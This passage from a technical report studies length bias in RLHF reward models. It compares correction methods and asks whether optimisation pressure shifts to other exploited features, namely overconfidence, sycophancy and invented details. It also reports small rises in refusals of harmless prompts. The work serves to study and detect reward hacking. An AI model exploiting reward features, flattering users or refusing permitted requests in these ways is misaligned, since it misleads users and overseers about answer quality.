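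Bu and colleagues compared policies from the same training step, after training had levelled off. This shows which reward model gives the better policy for a given amount of training, but a different reward model could give better answers at a given length. ODIN's policy tied with a policy whose answers were 27% longer, and the judge probably favours length. A developer who wanted answers of about 206 tokens would instead compare ODIN with an ordinary policy that also averaged 206 tokens, perhaps one from an earlier step or with a heavier KL penalty. Chen and colleagues made that kind of comparison and ODIN won, which is consistent with Bu and colleagues' result.

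The table also allows an indirect comparison at nearly equal length. The starting model averaged 198 tokens and lost to the ordinary policy by 34 points, while ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and lost by three. Eight extra tokens can hardly explain the difference, so training on ODIN's reward probably improved the answers in some other way. Even the policy trained on balanced data did better against the ordinary policy than the starting model did, although its answers were 37% shorter.

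Matching lengths discards any benefit of giving a fuller answer when the question needs one, and two policies with the same average length may give their longer answers to different prompts. Neither approach matches how far the policies have moved from the starting model, which affects how much they can exploit any feature.

Bu and colleagues probably used only about 100 prompts. When they split the results into two halves, every rate was a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests 50 prompts in each half. With 100 prompts, if the policies were equally good, a lead of 37 wins to 28 would arise by chance about a third of the time. The balanced-data policy's 45-to-25 loss would arise only about 2% of the time.

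### Prompts that need a long answer

A control that treats length as worthless on every prompt may do the most harm where readers want detail. To check this, Bu and colleagues split the prompts by whether annotators had chosen the longer or shorter of two answers. The last two rows show each policy's wins and losses against the ordinary policy.

| | Ordinary | Balanced data | ODIN | Prompt-dependent |
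|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's errors, longer answer chosen | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Reward model's errors, shorter answer chosen | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Policy's wins and losses, longer answer chosen | – | 20%; 56% | 26%; 40% | 40%; 30% |
| Policy's wins and losses, shorter answer chosen | – | 30%; 34% | 30%; 22% | 34%; 26% |

Both older controls corrected many errors that favoured long answers but introduced nearly as many, or more, that favoured short ones. Because longer answers won more often in the data, overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1% with balancing and 57.9% with ODIN. Likewise, ODIN's policy beat the ordinary one where annotators had chosen the shorter answer and lost where they had chosen the longer one.

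The split is only a rough guide to which prompts need detail, because annotators saw just two answers to each question and may have preferred the longer one for being correct or better written. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would also be right on every pair where annotators preferred the longer answer and wrong on every pair where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group can therefore fall because a model relies less on length, even if it judges quality just as well. Zhao and colleagues make this point in defence of FiMi-RM, whose accuracy on that group fell from 80.7% to 73.6%.

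The prompt-dependent method keeps ODIN's two outputs but doesn't discard the length score. A third output reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

A request to explain something to a five-year-old might get a large weight, while a question about what makes garlic spicy might get a small one. The researchers used Reddit forums about academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice to test whether the weights were sensible. They measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed when they lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the other, or did the reverse. The prompt-dependent model relied more on length in forums where people's ratings followed length more closely. ODIN relied little on length in any of the forums.

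On WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, this model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (63.2% against 62.2%). It had no such advantage with Llama 3 8B or Vicuna-13B, although the new method still beat balancing and ODIN on both. The method also gives the policy a renewed incentive to pad its answers when a prompt has a large weight. The policy's answers were 15% longer after training, and only the judge's preference suggests that the extra words were useful.

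*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai et al., 2026) trains reward models and policies to resist length bias and to follow explicit length instructions. This handles requests for two paragraphs or fifty words, but when the user doesn't specify a length, the model must still work out how much detail the question needs.

### Facts, reasoning and instructions

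If length control only taught policies to please the judge in a new way, the improvement should disappear on tests with fixed answers. Chat training rarely adds knowledge, so usually the best one can expect on such tests is that scores don't fall. Chen and colleagues ran four of them on policies matched for average answer length: MMLU; BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks; DROP, a set of questions about numbers in a passage; and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

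| | Before training | ODIN, 230 tokens | Ordinary, 230 tokens | ODIN, 260 tokens | Ordinary, 260 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 36.9 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 37.6 |
| DROP | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.7 | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| MMLU | 49.8 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 34.6 | 33.7 |

ODIN caused no measurable harm and improved scores only slightly. Its largest lead over the ordinary reward was about one point on TruthfulQA, or eight of the test's 817 questions. The version of TruthfulQA used here is multiple-choice, as is MMLU. In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment, multiple-choice scores held steady while accuracy on written trivia answers fell sharply, so multiple-choice tests could miss a similar drop in ODIN's policies.

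The DPO policies trained with FiMi-RM did better on two broader tests. On MT-Bench, where an AI judge scores two-part conversations out of ten, the average rose from 4.44 to 4.82 for Qwen and from 3.53 to 3.99 for Gemma. Qwen improved mainly on the follow-up questions. IFEval uses a program rather than a judge to check whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Scores rose from 17.4% to 19.0% for Qwen and from 18.0% to 19.6% for Gemma. Each gain is about nine of the test's roughly 540 prompts, which could easily be noise. Neither Chen's group nor Zhao's checked how often the trained policies made false statements in ordinary, open-ended answers.

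When the reward depends on whether a checkable final answer is right, charm and neat formatting don't affect it, so optimisation has fewer other features to exploit. The greater danger is overcorrection. If a correct answer earns one point and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a correct solution of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, and the policy would score higher by giving up at once. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that naive length penalties hurt performance. More selective penalties, such as the one on repeated phrases described earlier, have done better. But some developers also use a learned model to grade each reasoning step. Such graders tend to give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same, which again rewards verbosity.

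### What people preferred

Of the five groups whose trained policies this section compares, only Chen's and Shen's are known to have asked people to judge the policies. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together so that their combined output predicted annotators' choices. The main model had seven billion parameters. The other had 560 million and was trained with a higher learning rate and random noise in its input, so that it would learn crude patterns such as length and little else. Because the small model accounted for length, training pushed the main model less towards learning it. PPO then used only the main model.

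| | Shen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | PPO with the ordinary reward | PPO or ReMax with the ordinary reward and a length penalty |
| Raters | Number not reported | Eight college students |
| Sample | "Limited"; size not reported | 60 prompts per comparison, at least three ratings for each |
| Instructions | Choose the better answer or a tie; criteria not reported | Judge intent, clarity, directness and brevity |
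| Length | About 15% shorter than the opponent's | Matched on average, at 230–260 tokens |
| Result | 57.5%, with ties as half a win | Raters preferred ODIN in every comparison |

In Shen and colleagues' test, AI judges favored the length-controlled policy over ordinary PPO slightly more than people did (59.6% for GPT-4 and 61.4% for AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators). People also preferred the length-controlled policy to the model before PPO, but by less (54.2%). The smaller preference suggests that ordinary PPO made the answers slightly worse and that length control mostly prevented this damage.

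Without a sample size, it is hard to know how reliable the 57.5% is. A result of that size would need about 170 comparisons to exclude an even split with 95% confidence. The length-controlled answers were also shorter, so the raters may have been rewarding brevity.

The ODIN study deals with that objection by matching average lengths, and it is the better evidence that people notice an improvement beyond brevity. ODIN's advantage was greatest at 260 tokens, where policies trained on the ordinary reward had the most room for padding. But the study used 60 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points around an even split, and the paper shows the exact rates only in a chart. Raters were also instructed to mark down repetition and needless detail. That standard is reasonable, but it makes the study more a test of whether ODIN reduces padding than of whether readers would prefer its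 answers without those instructions.

Neither study can show whether the policies had begun to exploit features other than length. The students had no instructions to check facts, and a confident tone or clearer formatting may have swayed them.

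## How can displacement be detected, and does controlling more features prevent it?

Answers from the trained policies can show whether a length control has caused displacement, but a fixed collection of scored answers can't in general, however large it is. Correcting for more features at once can stop a policy from exploiting those features, but the policy can still switch to any feature left uncorrected.

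### The outcomes in symbols

Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by comparing two ideal policies. Let π be the best policy under the original reward and π′ the best policy under the corrected one, with the same starting policy and the same β. For each feature j,

Δj = average of feature j under π′ − average of feature j under π

and for true quality,

ΔJ = average quality under π′ − average quality under π

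| | Δj = 0 for every other spurious feature | Δj ≠ 0 for at least one |
|---|---|---|
| ΔJ > 0 | Real improvement | Improvement with some displacement |
| ΔJ = 0 | No effect | Displacement without benefit |
| ΔJ < 0 | Overcorrection | Harmful displacement |

The columns cover only spurious features other than length. A feature is spurious if average quality doesn't depend on it among audit answers that share a prompt and match on every other listed feature.

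The result therefore depends on which features the developer lists as spurious. The GRPO policies trained at λ = 8 count as harmful displacement only because Lamparth and colleagues listed stated confidence as spurious. If a developer considered confidence part of what makes an answer useful, the same measurements would count as overcorrection.

The table also counts every nonzero change, including harmless ones such as fewer exclamation marks in a shorter answer. For real data, Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes within the margin of error. But with ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. This rule will also count trivial changes in a large study and may miss serious ones in a small study. As an alternative, Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes below a chosen fraction of the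 original level. That seems better for deciding whether a change matters, if the study is large enough to measure it.

### What a fixed set of answers can't show

Suppose a benchmark records everything one could want about each answer in its audit set: the original score, the corrected score, every listed feature and even the true quality. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is still not enough. For any β, they construct four starting policies for which all of these records are identical, but the same correction leads to four different outcomes. Any score B computed from the audit set must satisfy

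B(policy 1) = B(policy 2) = B(policy 3) = B(policy 4)

so it can't distinguish real improvement, improvement with some displacement, harmful displacement and overcorrection.

The proof uses the linear model from earlier in this report. Call the three features length, formatting and correctness. True quality is correctness alone, the reward is length + formatting + correctness, and the correction deletes length. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated. In the starting policies' own answers, length is correlated with the other two to varying degrees, and the formula for the best policy gives

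change in formatting = −(correlation of length with formatting) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with correctness) / β

With β equal to 1, the four policies are:

| Length–formatting correlation | Length–correctness correlation | Change in formatting | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real improvement |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with some displacement |
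| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful displacement |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark never includes the two correlations that decide the outcome, because they belong to the starting policy and not to the audit answers.

Formatting falls in both displacement rows, but the proof still holds if the length–formatting correlation is −0.5 instead of 0.5. Formatting then rises by 0.5 in both rows, so the theorem also covers displacement in the ordinary sense, where another feature increases.

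A benchmark that only ranks answers also can't detect when a correction changes the scale of the scores and therefore the effective strength of the KL penalty.

### How much fixed tests are still worth

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, optimised policies against them, and measured how far each policy fell short of the best available. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

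In a smaller comparison by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the worst of four PPO policies, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The policies' average results differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so this ranking could easily be noise.

There is also an exception to the theorem. If the audit answers come from the starting policy itself, and β is known, a developer can estimate what the ideal policy would do by giving each answer the weight

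e^(reward / β)

and computing weighted averages of quality and of each feature within each prompt. Doing this with the original and corrected rewards gives estimates of ΔJ and every Δj without training anything.

These estimates become unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, because a few answers get nearly all the weight. In the linear model, N weighted answers are only about as informative as N × e^(−2 × KL) ordinary ones. With 64 answers to a prompt, this is equivalent to about nine ordinary answers if the KL divergence is 1, and less than one if it is 3. The method could be a low-compute first check on light training, but not on a policy that has had time to find rare exploits.

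### What the policies' own answers can show

The second, more encouraging theorem shows that the sign of ΔJ and the values of Δj always identify the right cell if a test includes answers from both π and π′, their true quality, and the list of spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem also applies to DPO with a built-in length penalty, since it needs only the two policies, not an explicit reward model.

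In practice, developers must estimate true quality because it can't be measured directly. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. For example, if a policy became more confident about medicine and less confident about law, its average confidence might not change.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena already use policies' own answers and give some indication of ΔJ, but neither reports how other features have changed.

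### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 works on correcting biases in reward models and preference training, many of them about length.

| Evidence in the work, or in later tests of it | Works |
|---|---|
| Estimated quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Estimated quality rose, but without adequate measurement of other features | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the effect on quality | 13 |

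None of the 30 reported enough to establish a real improvement without displacement. This is a serious gap in the research, but it isn't evidence that displacement occurred. The five failures don't confirm displacement either, because nobody measured the other features and overcorrection could explain all five.

The five also vary in strength. Two are the length corrections from the best-of-64 comparison described earlier, where the losses came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another two involve balancing the training data, and one of these is the policy that clearly lost to ordinary PPO in Bu and colleagues' experiment. The fifth is Park and colleagues' length-penalised DPO, for which the evidence is stronger than their own account suggests. At one value of β, Lamparth and colleagues put the win rate on Reddit summaries at about 56% without the penalty and 45% with it. With 256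 answers per policy, an 11-point gap would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. However, this was the worst of several settings, each with a single training run, and the judge's bias toward longer answers could still explain part of the gap.

Among the twelve with gains, only three works tracked any feature beyond task results, and for two of them that feature was length.

One of the 13 undetermined works contains a hint of a shift towards refusals. Wang and colleagues reweighted a reward model's training pairs to improve its results on RM-Bench. Accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on one subset of safety questions, where the right choice is a long, helpful answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal. They traced the fall to their method giving less weight to training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. The reward model may have learned to score refusals higher,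 or it may have stopped giving enough credit for useful detail. Nobody trained a policy on the reward model, so the effect on a policy's behaviour is unknown.

### A test for one length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting policies from different model families, tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and trying the correction at partial strength. The plan below applies their advice to a penalty of four points per 100 tokens and adds checks based on the experiments in earlier sections.

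1. Before training, list the features that should not change and decide how large a change would matter.
2. Sample 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts from each starting policy. Measure how length correlates with every listed feature and with correctness among answers to the same prompt. These correlations predict which way each feature will move.
3. Use best-of-64 selection with and without the penalty as a rehearsal. If the selected answers already show a problem, there is little reason to pay for training.
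4. Train each starting policy with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, keeping β fixed and using at least four random seeds. With two starting policies, this takes 40 runs.
5. Repeat the runs at 0 and 4 points with the KL divergence matched. Report the standard deviation of the reward in every run, since a change in scale acts like a change in β.
6. Compare the policies' answers to new prompts, using the measures below.

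| Feature | Measure | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Stated probability compared with accuracy; share of answers with a caveat | Open questions with known answers |
| Sycophancy | How often the policy endorses a false claim and rejects a true one | User claims, half of them true |
| Refusals | Share of requests refused | Harmless requests on sensitive topics |
| Formatting | Bold phrases and list items, in total and per 100 words | General requests |
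| Repetition | Share of word sequences that repeat | General requests and hard problems |
| Invented details | Share of checkable claims that are false | Questions about people and events |

Quality should be measured separately, and a good start is to score written answers to questions with known solutions, because multiple-choice tests did not detect the loss of accuracy in the GRPO experiment. For open-ended requests, an AI judge should not share the reward model's instructions or training data. People should also compare a sample of answers at matched length. Some prompts should need a long answer, since length controls have done the most harm there.

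| Quality | Other features | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | A real improvement, as far as the list goes |
| Rises | One gets worse | Improvement with displacement; the developer must decide whether the trade is worthwhile |
| Rises at 2 points, falls at 4 | Steady | The penalty is too strong; use the smaller one |
| Falls at every strength | Steady | Length was carrying useful information; try another kind of control |
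| Falls | One gets worse | Harmful displacement, or two separate side effects of brevity |
| Steady | Steady | No effect; check whether the policies differ at all |

The matched runs help identify the cause. If a feature increases only when the KL divergence is matched, spare optimisation has probably moved to it. If it also increases at the same β, the more likely causes are a negative correlation with length or a penalty that rewards brevity. Runs on the token penalty alone would isolate the effect of brevity.

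The partial-strength runs can help find a better setting only when the relationship between quality and correction strength is curved, as it is if answers can be both too long and too short. In the linear model, quality changes in proportion to the strength of the correction, so a half-strength penalty does half the harm of the full one, and no partial penalty helps unless the full one does.

Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment covers only part of this plan. Neither of its penalties improved trivia accuracy, which under the rule above suggests that information was lost, not that the penalty was too large. However, a penalty below 4 might have done better.

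Four seeds may also be too few. The spread between runs at λ = 8 implies a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so estimating the average to within five points would take about 25 runs. A developer who can't do that many should at least report every run separately.

### Correcting seven features at once

If pressure can move from length to other features, one response is to correct those features too. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, edits the last layer of a reward model to correct for length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy, and emojis and exclamation marks.

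The method first trains a small network on the reward model's internal states and reserves one output for each feature. Simple text measurements, such as word counts, teach each output what to track. For most features, rewritten answers with more or less of the feature also show it which way to move. The researchers then find the direction C in the internal states that varies with each output, and edit the last layer's weights w:

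new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

When λ is 1, this is algebraically the same as removing direction C from the internal state, as *One Bias After Another* does for length. BiasReducer finds the direction differently and chooses a separate λ for each feature so that accuracy on ordinary preference data falls by no more than a set amount. For a new set of answers, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This step doesn't require labels showing which answers are better.

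Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and 18.0 on the Arena style conflicts. On JudgeBiasBench, a set of pairs designed to expose superficial preferences, accuracy rose by 6.9 points. The pairs include appeals to authority and emotional tone, which are not among the seven features, but the average doesn't show whether accuracy improved on those two.

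Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO, one using RM-Mistral-7B with the edits and one using it without them. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10 and also scored unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy, for which lower scores are better.

| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
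| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is closer to the right test than most published results, because it measures quality and more than one feature on policies trained with and without the correction. With the correction, answers were shorter and less sycophantic than with the original reward, and quality held steady or improved.

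The comparison leaves several questions unanswered. Sycophancy was one of the features the method could correct, so it was not strictly an off-target feature. The comparison doesn't cover confidence, hedging, formatting or emojis, and quality ratings might not reflect a rise in confident errors. The table also has no margins of error, which matters because the differences in sycophancy are only 0.04 for one policy and 0.08 for the other. RM-Mistral-7B, the weakest of the five reward models on style conflicts, had more room to improve than most.

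### Corrections without a list

Other methods try to avoid listing features altogether. In Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, the reward model, called InfoRM, must compress each answer into a representation Z before scoring it. Training maximises

information Z carries about the preference − γ × information Z carries about the answers

where γ sets how strongly to compress. Anything that doesn't help to predict the annotators' choice costs something to keep, so the model tends to discard it.

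This should remove accidental patterns, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a bias that annotators share. If they tend to choose longer answers or answers with more bold text, those features help predict their choices, so the reward model can be expected to keep using them even if they are irrelevant to quality.

Miao and colleagues also use the compressed representation to look for exploitation during training. They measure how far an answer's representation z lies from those of the starting policy's answers, which have mean m and covariance S:

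distance² = (z − m)′ S⁻¹ (z − m)

If the starting policy's representations follow a normal distribution, this distance has a known distribution too. The researchers flag an answer if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's answers would be expected to lie as far out. A rising share of flagged answers is a warning, and a developer can respond by stopping training or penalizing the distance. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward were consistently outliers, while ordinary answers from the trained policies were not.

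This kind of check can catch an exploit that nobody has named, which a list of features cannot. But it detects only exploits that change the compressed representation, so it could miss a feature that the compression discards. It could also miss a small shift that affects every answer, such as slightly higher confidence.

With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on InfoRM consistently beat those trained on an ordinary reward model, and the distance penalty improved them further. Win rates alone can't show whether those policies used more of some other feature that also raises GPT-4's ratings. DIR, a more recent information-based method, could in principle remove nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones, but Lamparth and colleagues classify it as undetermined because its results don't separate bias removal from general gains on tasks.

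Causal methods start by assuming which features can make an answer good. RRM, by Tianqi Liu and colleagues, adds pairs in which an answer written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, like the pairs Singhal and colleagues tried. Length or formatting alone can't identify the better answer in such a pair, so the reward model has to use the content. According to Lamparth and colleagues, DPO with this reward model raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5% while shortening the answers. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Length was the only feature anyone tracked in the trained policy.

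CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues, instead uses a language model to identify the qualities that should make an answer to each question good, and builds training pairs around them. It is one of the few methods with a published measurement of an off-target feature. After DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the uncorrected reward model, and answers were about 4% shorter. But in best-of-N selection, the refusal rate on harmless prompts was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the uncorrected reward model, at every N. This increase is small and may not be real, since the results have no margins of error. Still, it shows that measuring one more feature can reveal a possible trade-off in a method that otherwise looks successful.

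A third causal approach, from another team led by Wang, penalises a reward model when its internal representations differ between groups of answers, such as short and long ones. After PPO, this reduced planted biases in tasks based on Yelp and IMDB reviews. One version lowered accuracy on the IMDB task by up to 21 points, although those runs may simply have failed. If longer answers are better on average, making the representations similar will also remove some legitimate information.

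Averaging several reward models requires no assumptions about causes, and it helps when the models' errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies selected with such ensembles were better than those selected with a single reward model. But exploits that worked on every model in the ensemble survived, including a preference for longer summaries.

### Biases that one direction can't remove

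Some biases are hard to correct even when a developer knows about them. *One Bias After Another* found that removing a single direction worked fairly well for length and hedging, but not for sycophancy or for preferences for particular language models' writing styles.

Sycophancy is difficult to correct because agreement is good or bad depending on whether the user is right. Suppose a reward model gives one point for agreeing with the user, right or wrong. Ideally, it would add a point for agreeing with a correct user and subtract one for agreeing with an incorrect user. Deleting the agreement direction gives zero points in both cases, which removes the reward for confirming something true along with the reward for flattery. This fits the earlier result that the correction reduced agreement with both right and wrong suggestions. A better correction would have to use information in the reward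 model about whether the user is right, which a single direction for agreement doesn't contain.

A model's writing style is a different problem because it involves many features, and removing one direction could leave the others in place. Although BiasReducer's edits reduced sycophancy in the policies above, they are also linear, so there is little reason to expect them to do much better on such biases.

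### Features nobody listed

The linear model shows why good results on the measured features are weak evidence about the others. Suppose a reward gives weights of 1 to length, 0.5 to formatting, 0.3 to confidence, 0.2 to invented details and 0.5 to correctness. The five features are uncorrelated, β is 1, and nobody measures invented details.

| Correction | Formatting | Confidence | Invented details | Correctness |
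|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Length only, same KL | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Length, formatting and confidence, same KL | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.19 |
| Length, formatting and confidence, same β | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the third row, every listed feature is back at its starting level, but correctness and invented details have both more than doubled. The policy gains 2.5 units of correctness for each unit of invention in every row, because correcting the listed features does not change the relative weights of the unlisted ones. Whether the third row is better than the first depends on how much harm the inventions do. Keeping β fixed, as in the last row, avoids the increase in invention but loses the extra correctness.

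Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for several features can at most show that there was no displacement among the features measured. A developer can extend the list of features with an automated search like the one that found the preference for invented evidence. Such a search usually examines a reward model's scores on existing answers, so the developer still has to measure whatever it finds in the trained policies. Running the search on answers from policies trained with and without the length control would be more direct, because it would look for any difference between the two sets of answers instead of starting from a list.
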